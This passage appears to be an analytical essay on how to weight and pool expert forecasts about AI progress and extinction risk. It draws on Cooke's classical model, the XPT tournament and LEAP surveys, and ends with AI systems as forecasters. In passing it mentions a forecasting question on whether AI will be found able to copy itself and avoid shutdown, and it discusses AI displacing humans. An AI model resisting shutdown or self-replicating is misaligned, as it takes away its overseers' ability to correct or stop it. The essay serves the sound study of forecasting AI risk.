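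AI Impacts pays many ESPAI respondents $50 each, whatever they answer. LEAP pays experts about $167 for each monthly survey and adds prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. Nobody has published a comparison showing whether the prizes improve LEAP's forecasts. Pay doesn't seem to explain effort well, since superforecasters get half as much as experts but spend about twice as long on each survey (90 minutes compared with 44).

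Accuracy prizes don't work for events due in 2100, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring. In the basic version, described by Karger and colleagues, the organizers randomly split a group of proven forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each team predicts the other's median forecast, so the organizers can score everyone as soon as both have answered.

The other team consists of similar people with the same task and evidence. If you expect them to think hard and aim for the truth, your best prediction of their answer is your own best estimate of the truth. The same is true for them, so both teams giving their best estimates is what game theory calls an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

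But it is not the only equilibrium. If forecasters expect everyone else to say 50%, or to repeat a figure from a famous survey, their best strategy is to do the same. John Maynard Keynes described the same problem when he compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the rules have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Assigning forecasters to random teams with no contact helps prevent collusion, but forecasters can still converge on a well-known number without communicating.

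Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. A forecaster might believe that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening but expect the other team's median to be 1%. If her penalty is the squared gap between her answer and that median, she expects to lose 0.0081 by saying 10% and nothing by saying 1%. Similarly, someone who had seen an unreleased reasoning model in 2024 would have had good reason to forecast high benchmark scores, but would have been rewarded more for predicting the answers of people who hadn't seen it. This is a serious drawback in a field where the main errors have been shared ones.

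Karger and colleagues propose using the method as a supplement, asking forecasters to predict both the event and the other team's forecast. They would trust the score for predicting the other team's forecast only as far as it proves useful.

A related method scores each person against the crowd's combined forecast. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes this as a way to find capable forecasters sooner, since it takes about 100 questions with real outcomes to tell skill from luck. The method has the same weakness, because someone who is right when the crowd is wrong gets a bad score.

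LEAP's much-criticized question about the panel's verdict in 2030 has one advantage over reciprocal scoring, which is that the people whose votes decide the answer will have seen what happened by then. For questions with a date but no clean measure, a later verdict by informed people is a better target than what other forecasters believe today.

### A panel that would have been easier to score

Combining forecasts and comparing them with a trend have direct support from the XPT. IDEA has support from geopolitics, and most of the rest is conjecture. A panel of 40 people in four groups of ten could use the better-supported methods and test the others as it went along:

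1. Every quarter, the organizers ask 13 questions that will have public answers within a year. After two years that makes 104, enough to begin to separate skill from luck. No more than a third concern what the best AI models can do. The others cover things like revenue, electricity, use at work, new laws and reported accidents.
2. For quantities, panelists give the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. For events, they give a probability by a fixed date. If a question asks when something will happen, they first give the probability that it ever will.
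3. The organizers write two versions of each important question and assign them at random. They publish both results, whether or not they agree.
4. Each question comes with the latest value, its date, its margin of error and several years of history. The chart uses a logarithmic or log-odds axis where growth has been proportional.
5. Everyone answers privately. Then two of the groups discuss the question for a week, while the other two see only each other's numbers. Everyone answers again. The groups swap roles each quarter, which supplies the comparison that the IDEA study lacked.
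6. Only after the second answer do panelists see the trend forecast. They may change their answer once more if they explain why, and the organizers score all three answers.
7. The headline forecast is the median. The organizers announce this before anyone answers, and they also publish every individual forecast without names.
8. Payment rises in a straight line with a proper score, with no special prize for first place. For events after 2030, panelists give their own belief and also predict another group's median. Only the prediction earns money, and the organizers publish the two separately.
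9. For probabilities below 1%, half the panel answers in percentages and half in "1 in X". Everyone then compares the event with a run of coin tosses. Panelists also say how the answers to particular short-run questions would change these estimates.

At LEAP's rates, the whole panel would cost a modest $126,000 or so over two years, plus extra for the discussions and repeated answers. LEAP's surveys have five or six questions each, so 104 questions are equivalent to about 19 surveys, or roughly $3,200 and 14 hours per expert over the two years.

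## Whether past accuracy justifies giving an expert more weight

A panel that asks its members 104 questions in two years could score each member's accuracy and give the better forecasters more weight, as Cooke's classical model does. This will improve its forecasts of next year's benchmarks only if people who forecast some questions well tend to forecast similar ones well too. Risk analysts have tested this on dozens of panels, none of them about AI. Weighting will improve the panel's estimate of extinction risk only if accuracy over a year or two is also a sign of good judgment about the rest of the century. Hardly anyone has been able to test whether accuracy carries over to such distant forecasts.

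### Weights tested on new questions

Performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions used to set them in 32 of the 33 studies analyzed by Colson and Cooke (2017) in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. This is weak evidence for performance weighting, because the weights favor whoever happened to do well on those questions. The ideal test would use the target questions, but their answers seldom become known.

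Colson and Cooke therefore held back some of the seed questions. In a study with ten seed questions, they used eight to set the weights, combined the experts' forecasts, and scored the result on the other two. They repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and averaged the scores. They scored equal weights on the same held-back questions, using Cooke's combined score (calibration times informativeness) for both methods. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights scoring higher in at least 26 studies would be about 0.001.

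In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them. The probability of a result this strong occurring by chance is less than one in five million.

The advantage of performance weights over equal weights is very probably real, but much smaller than it looks on the original seeds. In the 33 studies, performance weights scored about 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the seeds used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on held-back seeds. The ratio on held-back seeds was 1.02 in the Great Lakes study of invasive species and 0.44 in the worst case, a San Diego study of surgical procedures.

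Getting this advantage also takes most of a typical study's seeds. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with only 20% of the seeds, performance weights won 19 of 33 studies, which could easily be luck. They prefer the 80% split because weights from eight seeds out of ten resemble those a real study would use. That is sensible, and the result doesn't depend entirely on choosing that split. Averaged over all the splits they tried, performance weights won 23 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

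### Narrower ranges, worse calibration

Performance weights outperform equal weights on held-back questions because they give more informative forecasts. In the 33 studies, their forecasts were about twice as informative. Their calibration was worse, with an average score of 0.43 across the 49 studies, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

Colson and Cooke regard a gap of this size as small, since the scores of experts on one panel often differ by a factor of several thousand. But testing on only two questions shrinks the differences between forecasts' scores. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would average only about 0.56. A forecast with sound medians would average 0.54 if its 90% ranges contained about 88% of the true values, and 0.43 if they contained only about three-quarters. This conversion is rough, because some studies held back more than two questions, but it suggests that performance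 weights made the ranges narrower and calibration noticeably worse.

This could be a bad tradeoff for AI. Most of the results that embarrassed the AI panels fell near or beyond the upper end of a forecaster's range, and a method that narrows ranges would produce more of them. A client who has to prepare for surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights, even though they score worse on Cooke's combined measure.

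Performance weights also seem to bring the central forecast closer to the truth. Cooke and colleagues compared four ways of getting a single number from a panel. Their results imply these typical errors, with the best method set to 1:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted mixture | 1.00 |
| Performance-weighted average of the experts' medians | 1.10 |
| Median of the equal-weight mixture | 1.22 |
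| Simple average of the experts' medians | 1.58 |

Cooke and colleagues describe the difference between the top and bottom rows as a 58% improvement. More than half of it comes from mixing the experts' whole distributions before taking the median, which doesn't require scoring the experts. Weighting accounts for the rest, reducing the error from 1.22 to 1.00. Cooke and colleagues seem to have measured these errors on the same seed questions that set the weights, so the true benefit of weighting is probably smaller.

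Better evidence comes from Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues, who tested every possible split of the seeds in 62 earlier studies. Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions on held-back seeds. The 75 million figure is less impressive than it sounds because each extra seed doubles the number of splits. A study with 17 seeds supplies over a hundred times as many as a study with ten, so a few large studies can dominate the total.

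### Few seeds and single winners

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to test whether Cooke's performance weights worked on new questions. In 2008 he took 14 studies, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and used them to forecast the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of the studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended his test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40.

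Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights, and he gave an example with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts have done equally well, and their weighted forecast is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining tosses favor the first expert, who gets four times the second's weight, and the weighted forecast of heads rises to

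(4/5 × 0.8) + (1/5 × 0.2) = 0.68.

It therefore gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens with every toss, because removing a result always shifts weight toward the expert who would have predicted it badly.

The example exaggerates the problem by assuming an exact tie. Averaged over all the sequences a fair coin can produce, the logarithmic score on removed tosses equals the score that weights set on nine tosses would get on a new toss. Part of what Cooke calls bias is therefore a real drawback of setting weights with so little data. His criticism of Clemen's test is still reasonable, because the test pooled all the forecasts of removed seeds and gave them a single calibration score, and the averages needn't match for that kind of score. Removing two seeds out of ten causes much the same distortion as removing one, so if the distortion matters, the 26 wins understate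 the value of the weights.

Lin and Cheng's results are harder to judge. Colson and Cooke note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from published ones for the same studies, and that Lin and Cheng didn't report checking their code against the standard software. Cooke co-wrote the analyses of the 33 and the 49 studies, but not Eggstaff's, which also found a significant advantage for performance weights. Later checks against the standard software found minor errors in Eggstaff's code, and as of 2017 nobody had recalculated the results with those errors corrected.

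In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected more broadly that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because a reliable and valid measure of substantive expertise is so difficult to construct. Cooke's calibration score is a limited measure, since someone who knows less than her colleagues can still score well if she judges her own uncertainty accurately.

A 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seeds, shows how unreliable the weights can be. Across the 560 ways to choose 13 of the seeds, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight went from no weight under some choices to all of it under others. Changing a few seeds could therefore replace one person's forecast with another's. Cooke and colleagues accept that held-back seeds validate the method in general and not any particular set of weights, which is a large concession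 because a client gets only one set.

On held-back seed questions, performance weights scored twice as high as equal weights in studies where one expert got all the weight, and 1.4 times as high in the rest. This helps answer the complaint that performance weighting relies too much on one person. The quality of the best expert mattered most. The ratio averaged 2.1 when that expert's own calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise. Performance weighting is therefore worthwhile when a panel has an outstanding member but achieves little otherwise. As a safeguard, Colson and Cooke reasonably suggest using equal weights in any study where performance weights win on the original seed questions but lose on the held-back ones.

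Nobody has scored the AI panels with the classical model, so we don't know whether they have members this good. A panel that gave all its weight to one person would also lose the benefit of taking the median. Judging by the size of that benefit in the XPT, the person would have to forecast better than about five-sixths of the others to match the median.

### Are the differences between experts only luck?

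If experts on a panel differ only by luck, it shouldn't matter who gave which answer. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each seed question, creating "scrambled experts" who each had a mix of real experts' answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and scored the scrambled experts as if they were real. If some real experts are consistently good, shuffling mixes their answers with worse ones and lowers the panel's best scores.

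The real panel's average calibration score was above the median of its shuffled versions in 42 studies, and above their 95th percentile in 20. Only two or three studies would be expected above the 95th percentile by luck alone.

Some panels may still have no lasting differences between their members. Cooke and colleagues estimate the share at about 22% by adding up p-values, but a p-value is not the probability that a particular finding is false. A simpler estimate uses the seven panels that fell below the median. Panels with only random differences would fall below it half the time, so about 14 panels, or 29%, may have been of this kind.

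Experts can differ in skill by too little for ten questions to measure, and weighting them by their scores could then add more error than it removes. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that anyone who rejects luck as the explanation must also reject equal weights. The tests on held-back seeds are better evidence for weighting, because they check whether the weights are worth using.

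### Accuracy to 2025 and beliefs about 2100

All of these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions from the same study. Applying the results to target questions requires the further assumption that accuracy on seed questions predicts accuracy on target questions. With AI, the two can be very different, since a seed question may be about a benchmark score and a target question about the survival of humanity.

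The XPT was partly meant to test whether short-run accuracy could help decide how much weight to give each forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, at about the third percentile. The scoring could therefore detect large differences in accuracy, but it found none between superforecasters and experts.

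The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants in the most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

With 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so a strong link between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk would have shown up. The absence of one is decent evidence against the idea that either the people who worry about extinction or the people who dismiss it are simply bad forecasters.

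The link between beliefs and real skill could be stronger than that. Each participant forecast only some of the short-run questions, and it takes about 100 questions to separate skill from luck. If a fifth of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, any correlation with skill would be multiplied by √0.2, or about 0.45, so a true correlation of 0.34 would appear as 0.15. The margin of error is also wider for smaller groups, and would be about 0.37 for 30 specialists in a single field.

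The correlation also can't show who is right about 2100, since it compares accuracy with beliefs and nobody knows which beliefs are correct. What it does show is that moderate weights based on these scores would barely change the panel's answer. For any set of weights,

weighted average − simple average = r × (σ_w / w̄) × σ_x,

where r is the correlation between weights and beliefs, w̄ and σ_w are the mean and standard deviation of the weights, and σ_x is the standard deviation of the beliefs. When r is zero, weighting changes nothing. Suppose that r is 0.15, that the weights vary by as much as their mean, and that one standard deviation of belief is a factor of ten in the probability. A panel whose estimate was 1% would then move to 1.4%, or to 0.7% if the correlation were negative. That is far too little to matter when the two groups differ eightfold. Cooke's weights can be much more uneven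 than this, but if one person in 169 got all the weight, the panel's estimate of extinction would just be that person's opinion.

The choice of seed questions could matter more than the scores. On the four AI questions, domain experts put two to four times as much probability on the outcomes as superforecasters did, and the AI experts also gave the higher estimate of extinction risk. Using only those questions would shift weight toward people who worry more, while using all 38 would treat the groups about equally. Reciprocal scoring would shift weight the other way, because its best performers gave lower estimates of extinction risk than their colleagues. Each choice is defensible, so the analyst has to make it before seeing how it affects the weights.

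### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The tournament's organizers also tried a more direct approach, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine superforecasters and two domain experts were skeptical of AI risk. The other eleven participants were domain experts who were concerned about it, whom the organizers found through the funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. Both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100.

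Both groups estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. From start to end, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

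The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding don't seem to explain the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly notes that people in the same organizations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. Experts in other fields can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

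One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and about AI's near-term economic effects, which take up most of the public argument, were not strong by this measure.

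The concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the skeptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 830, so the odds differ by a factor of 208. Suppose both groups agree that some event is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if one isn't. When the event happens, both multiply their odds by three. The concerned group goes to 43% and the skeptics to 0.36%, but their odds still differ by a factor of 208. Evidence that both groups interpret the same way changes their odds without changing the ratio between them. The skeptics would need about five such independent events to reach the concerned group's original 20%.

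The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The concerned group gave an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the skeptics gave 90%. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, their forecasts imply that the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists is 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics. Almost all of their disagreement is about this risk, but benchmark forecasts only test views on whether such AI will arrive.

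Much of the disagreement is about how long the second step takes. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including big falls in population or well-being, the median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Someone with either set of views could still accurately forecast every AI benchmark through 2030.

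Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague might have noticed something important. But it suggests that members of each group don't form their opinions independently, and that eleven people who share a view count as fewer than eleven separate judgments.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of event the skeptics had in mind, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

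### When politics matters more than trends

Even a good record on AI may lose some of its value. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations when the future of AI depended mainly on technical progress. They did well by taking steady trends seriously, even when the results looked strange. What happens next will depend more on politics, international relations, the economy and culture, where extending a trend is much less useful. For example, extending a trend can't show whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs.

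Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before he led the work on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. He also got the size of the largest training run of 2024 about right. He was mostly wrong about society. He expected a bigger surge of AI propaganda than there was, and he expected AI to shift people's political views and the internet to split into separate ideological camps. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake in predicting that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

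The pattern is plausible, but two scenarios with the same lead author are thin evidence for it. Nardo lists the predictions without probabilities and sorts them into hits and misses after the fact. Each time Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was wrong about society, he had expected AI to change people's behavior sooner than it did. A forecaster could correct that specific bias, so these misses don't show that politics is unpredictable.

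If Nardo is right, the superforecasters' records should become more relevant, because they earned them mainly in tournaments on geopolitics. Those records would be a much stronger reason to trust them on whether a particular law will pass within the year than on how governments will respond to AI systems unlike any that exist today, because the tournament questions usually had answers within about a year and often had many precedents.

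The same uncertainty applies to AI forecasters. Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly their accuracy declines on other kinds, such as questions about what would happen if some other event occurred first. An AI system can answer thousands of questions, so researchers should be able to measure this decline much more precisely than they could with people.

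### Where the assumption is reasonable for AI

Someone who has forecast benchmark scores well for several years deserves extra weight on next year's scores, because the target question differs from the seed questions in little besides its date, as it did in many of Cooke's studies. The same applies to revenue or electricity use, as long as the seed questions are about the same quantity as the target. The AI Digest volunteers forecast benchmarks well but were badly wrong about revenue in the same survey, so a record on one shouldn't count for much on the other.

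The advantage shrinks quickly as the target question becomes less like the seed questions. Suppose again that a fifth of the variation in seed scores reflects lasting skill, and that short-run skill correlates with long-run skill at 0.5. Someone whose seed score is one standard deviation above average should be only about 0.22 standard deviations above average on the long-run question (√0.2 × 0.5). Both numbers are guesses, and nobody has measured the 0.5 for AI. But even fairly generous guesses leave a gap in expected skill too small to justify giving one person several times another's weight.

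Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are an intermediate case. Forecasters who keep underestimating benchmarks have probably misjudged the speed of progress, and the same misjudgment would make their dates too late. Their record should therefore count more the more their dates depend on that speed, and less the more they depend on things benchmarks don't measure, such as robotics or how readily companies reorganize work around machines.

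Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores doesn't justify giving an expert more weight on extinction by 2100, because those scores are such poor evidence of what powerful AI would do. A forecaster's record can still undermine one of her reasons, though. If she gives extinction a low probability because she expects AI to improve slowly, and it keeps improving faster than she predicts, she needs either another reason for that probability or a higher one.

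The XPT's next results, due in 2030, will at least allow the organizers to compare the same people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over eight. On one question, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one. If not, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

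## How to weight experts on AI now

The XPT's next results won't arrive until 2030, and anyone who needs a forecast before then has to weight the experts on a short record. An analyst can still do this in a disciplined way by adapting Cooke's procedure:

1. Write the target question first. Then choose seed questions on the same subject and in the same format, with answers due soon. If the target combines two fields, such as AI and virology, use seeds from both. Hanea and Nane advise trying out the questions on one or two specialists beforehand to find ambiguities.
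2. Before anyone answers, fix the scoring rule, the effective number of seeds, the amount of shrinkage in step 5 and the pooling rule.
3. Collect the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for quantities, and probabilities for events.
4. When the answers to the seeds come out, score the experts and turn the scores into weights.
5. Shrink the weights toward equality. If the scores give expert e a weight of wₑ on a panel of n people, use λwₑ + (1 − λ)/n instead. Setting λ to 0 gives equal weights, and setting it to 1 leaves the weights as they were.
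6. Pool the forecasts for the target question.
7. Repeat the calculation without each expert and each seed in turn, with λ at 0 and at 1, and with a different pooling rule. Publish all the answers.

Ideally the analyst would choose λ by trying several values on held-out seeds. A new AI panel won't have enough seeds for that, and 0.5 seems a reasonable starting point.

If every member of the panel scores very badly, λ should be 0. This may well happen with AI. Of 322 experts in Cooke's older studies, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05, compared with about 7% of the 222 combined forecasts that Hanea and Nane examined. When all the scores are below about 0.0001, the classical model can give all the weight to the expert with the highest score, even though that score is also very bad. Hanea and Nane think the evidence now supports equal weights in such cases.

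### The four benchmark results as seeds

The XPT's four AI results show how much the weights depend on the analyst's choices. An analyst could treat the domain experts and the superforecasters as two forecasters, assume that one of them is right about AI progress, and start at even odds. By Bayes' rule, each result then multiplies the odds in favor of the domain experts by the probability they gave it divided by the probability the superforecasters gave it. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so the domain experts get 65/66 of the weight, or about 98%.

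If R is the product of the ratios and the four results carry as much evidence as k independent ones, a rough correction is

weight = R^(k/4) / (1 + R^(k/4)).

With k = 1, the domain experts get about 74%.

Even 65 to 1 is probably too high. The published probabilities seem to be for a result at least as good as the actual one, but Bayes' rule uses the probability of the result itself. If both groups' forecasts followed bell curves of the same width, the odds would be about 16 to 1. The domain experts would then get 94% of the weight if the results were independent and 67% if they were counted as a single result.

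If all 38 resolved questions are used as seeds, the sensible weight is instead about 50%, because the two groups were almost equally accurate on them. But multiplying ratios can turn a tiny difference in accuracy into a huge difference in weight. If one group's logarithmic score were better by an average of 0.1 per question, which could easily be luck, the odds over 38 independent questions would be 45 to 1. This is a strong reason to shrink the weights.

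The best weight depends on what is being forecast. For next year's benchmark scores, the seed questions on AI are much more relevant than those on hydrogen or nuclear weapons, so 74% is a better starting weight than 50%. Shrinking it toward 50% with λ = 0.5 gives 62%. I wouldn't go higher, because the experts' lead on LEAP's question about the length of software tasks had disappeared by spring 2026.

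### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The analyst could apply these weights to the XPT's estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% from the AI experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters. Two common ways to pool them are to take the weighted average of the probabilities, or to convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), average those using the same weights and convert the result back to a probability.

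| Weight on domain experts | Reason for the weight | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal weights, or all 38 questions as seeds | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 62% | Halfway between 50% and 74% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 74% | Four AI results count as one | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 98% | Four AI results count as four | 3.0% | 2.9% |

The pooling rule matters about as much as the weights. Raising the weight from 50% to 74% increases the average probability by a bit over a third, and averaging log-odds instead of probabilities at equal weights lowers it by a bit over a third.

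Averaging probabilities makes sense if one group is right and the experts' weight is our probability that they are that group. It also suits decisions that depend on expected harm. If the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.38%, the expected number of deaths is the same as for a risk of about 1.7%.

Averaging log-odds makes sense if both groups' forecasts are noisy estimates of the same risk, and each group is as likely to put the odds ten times too high as ten times too low. On that view, 0.38% is too low and 3% is too high, and the best guess is roughly their geometric mean.

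Forecasts that are far too low distort the log-odds average more, and forecasts that are far too high distort the average probability more. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038%, a hundred times less, the average probability with equal weights would fall only from 1.7% to 1.5%, but the log-odds average would fall to 0.11%. If the experts had said 30%, the average probability would jump to 15%, while the log-odds average would rise to only 3.9%. People's answers about tiny probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked, so averaging log-odds gives a lot of influence to the panel's least reliable numbers. I would make the average probability the main figure for extinction and show the log-odds average next to it.

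One of the combined forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus weights forecasters by past performance and also extremizes, which means pushing the result toward 0 or 100%. Metaculus found that both this forecast and its ordinary community forecast did better than naive baselines on AI questions. Extremizing can help when forecasters have separate evidence, but it would be a mistake for extinction. For example, multiplying the equal-weight log-odds by 1.5 gives 0.11%, lower than either group's own estimate.

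"Equal weights" can mean equal weight for each person or for each group. With 25 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, weighting people equally gives the experts as a group 22% of the weight and lowers the average of the two groups' medians from 1.7% to about 1%. The analyst should decide which method to use before looking at the forecasts.

### Why benchmark weights may not apply to extinction

All the figures in the table are based on the assumption that groups that forecast AI benchmark results more accurately also deserve more trust on extinction. But benchmark results are mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive, so an analyst could apply the benchmark weights only to the timing part of the forecast.

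The XPT's follow-up question allows a rough calculation that weights the two groups separately on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070 and on how dangerous it would be. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the experts' median for extinction from 2% to 6% and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%. If nearly all the risk depends on AGI arriving by then, the experts implicitly gave its arrival a 33% chance and the superforecasters about 23%. Weighting the groups equally on the risk once AGI exists gives 3.5%. With that figure fixed, raising the experts' weight on arrival from 50% to 74% moves the overall extinction estimate from 0.98% to 1.07%. Making the same change to the weights on the groups' whole extinction estimates would move it from 1.1% to 1.5%.

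This calculation divides medians by medians and leaves out the possibility that faster progress also makes AI more dangerous. But it shows that the benchmark record can contribute little unless we assume that people who predict AI's abilities well also understand what AI will do with them. Nobody has shown that they do, so equal weights are the most defensible choice for the second part.

### Correcting a panel for its past bias

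An analyst could correct the forecasts instead of changing the weights. AI has mostly advanced faster than the panels' median forecasts for several years, so it's tempting to move all their dates earlier.

The XPT results don't show whether forecasts should be corrected by raising their medians or widening their ranges. On a bell curve, the four outcomes were on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the superforecasters' medians and 0.75 above the experts'. Either raising the superforecasters' medians by 1.4 standard deviations or making their ranges about one and a half times as wide would make the results look ordinary. For the next forecast, raising the medians would make an unusually slow year less likely, while widening the ranges would make it more likely.

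Overcorrecting is a serious danger, because one fast year can look just like a lasting bias. Suppose a panel's forecasts are always too low by b, and each year also brings a shared surprise, up or down, with standard deviation σ. The analyst sees last year's total error and corrects next year's forecast by some fraction of it. The expected squared error next year is then:

- with no correction, b² + σ²
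- with the full correction, 2σ²
- with half the correction, b²/4 + 5σ²/4.

The full correction helps only if the panel's lasting bias, b, is larger than a typical year's surprise, σ. If the panel has no bias, the full correction doubles the squared error. Applying half the correction is much safer, because it improves the forecast whenever b is more than about 0.58σ and adds less error when b is zero.

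Past forecasts give good reasons to be cautious about correcting experts' dates. Alexander thought the 2016 ESPAI panel's overall forecast was "just right", so by his assessment, moving its dates much earlier would have made it less accurate. *AI 2027* needs later dates. The AI Futures Project calculates that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. With the project's later estimate of 75%, the end would come in about December 2028, so the correction changed by about half a year within a few months.

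When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18 months. He derived this rule from the same 18 months of predictions he was judging, so it still needs a test on new ones.

An analyst should test a correction on questions that weren't used to estimate it. For example, scores on the five benchmarks that the AI Digest volunteers forecast rose on average about 15% more than they expected, so one might scale up their expected gains. If we estimate the scaling factor from four of the benchmarks, use it to correct the forecast for the fifth, and repeat this for each benchmark, the corrected forecasts are worse than the originals on three of the five. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the average error rises slightly, from 10.1 points to 10.7.

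That test was easy because all five results came from the same year and so shared any surprises from that year. A better test would hold out whole years, for example by estimating the correction from LEAP's 2025 forecasts and applying it to those from 2026.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had fixed the two mistakes that had made his forecasts too slow, and that he was more accurate afterwards. Adjusting his later forecasts for the errors in his early ones would have corrected the same mistakes twice. LEAP's panelists can also see their earlier misses, so an analyst should check whether their new forecasts have already adjusted for them.

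### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could join the panel as forecasters. Alexander reports that specialized systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind. The best evidence comes from ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on future events and compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events.

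Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a human result that has not been updated since. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the AI systems now answer different questions, and that with so many systems entering, one will eventually win by luck. The first objection is fair, and the institute warns that its statistical method for linking the 2024 forecasts to current ones grows less reliable over time. Luck is a weaker explanation now that 17 entries rank above the superforecasters on questions generated from data, though some of these entries come from the same company. The institute planned a new round with human superforecasters for fall 2026, which should help settle the matter.

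Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions won't necessarily do well on questions about AI. In the summer of 2026, the leading AI forecasting systems and human forecasters both rated a Millennium Prize solution that year very unlikely. The weight given to an AI system's forecasts about AI should therefore depend on its record on AI questions in particular, as it should for a human.

Four precautions seem necessary with AI systems. Seed questions must be about the future, since a model may have seen the answers to older questions in training. Systems built on the same few base models will tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them should share one weight. Many systems also read published forecasts and market prices, so their agreement with the human panel is only partly independent. Finally, the systems need a record of giving quantiles, and ForecastBench planned to add quantile questions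 in fall 2026.

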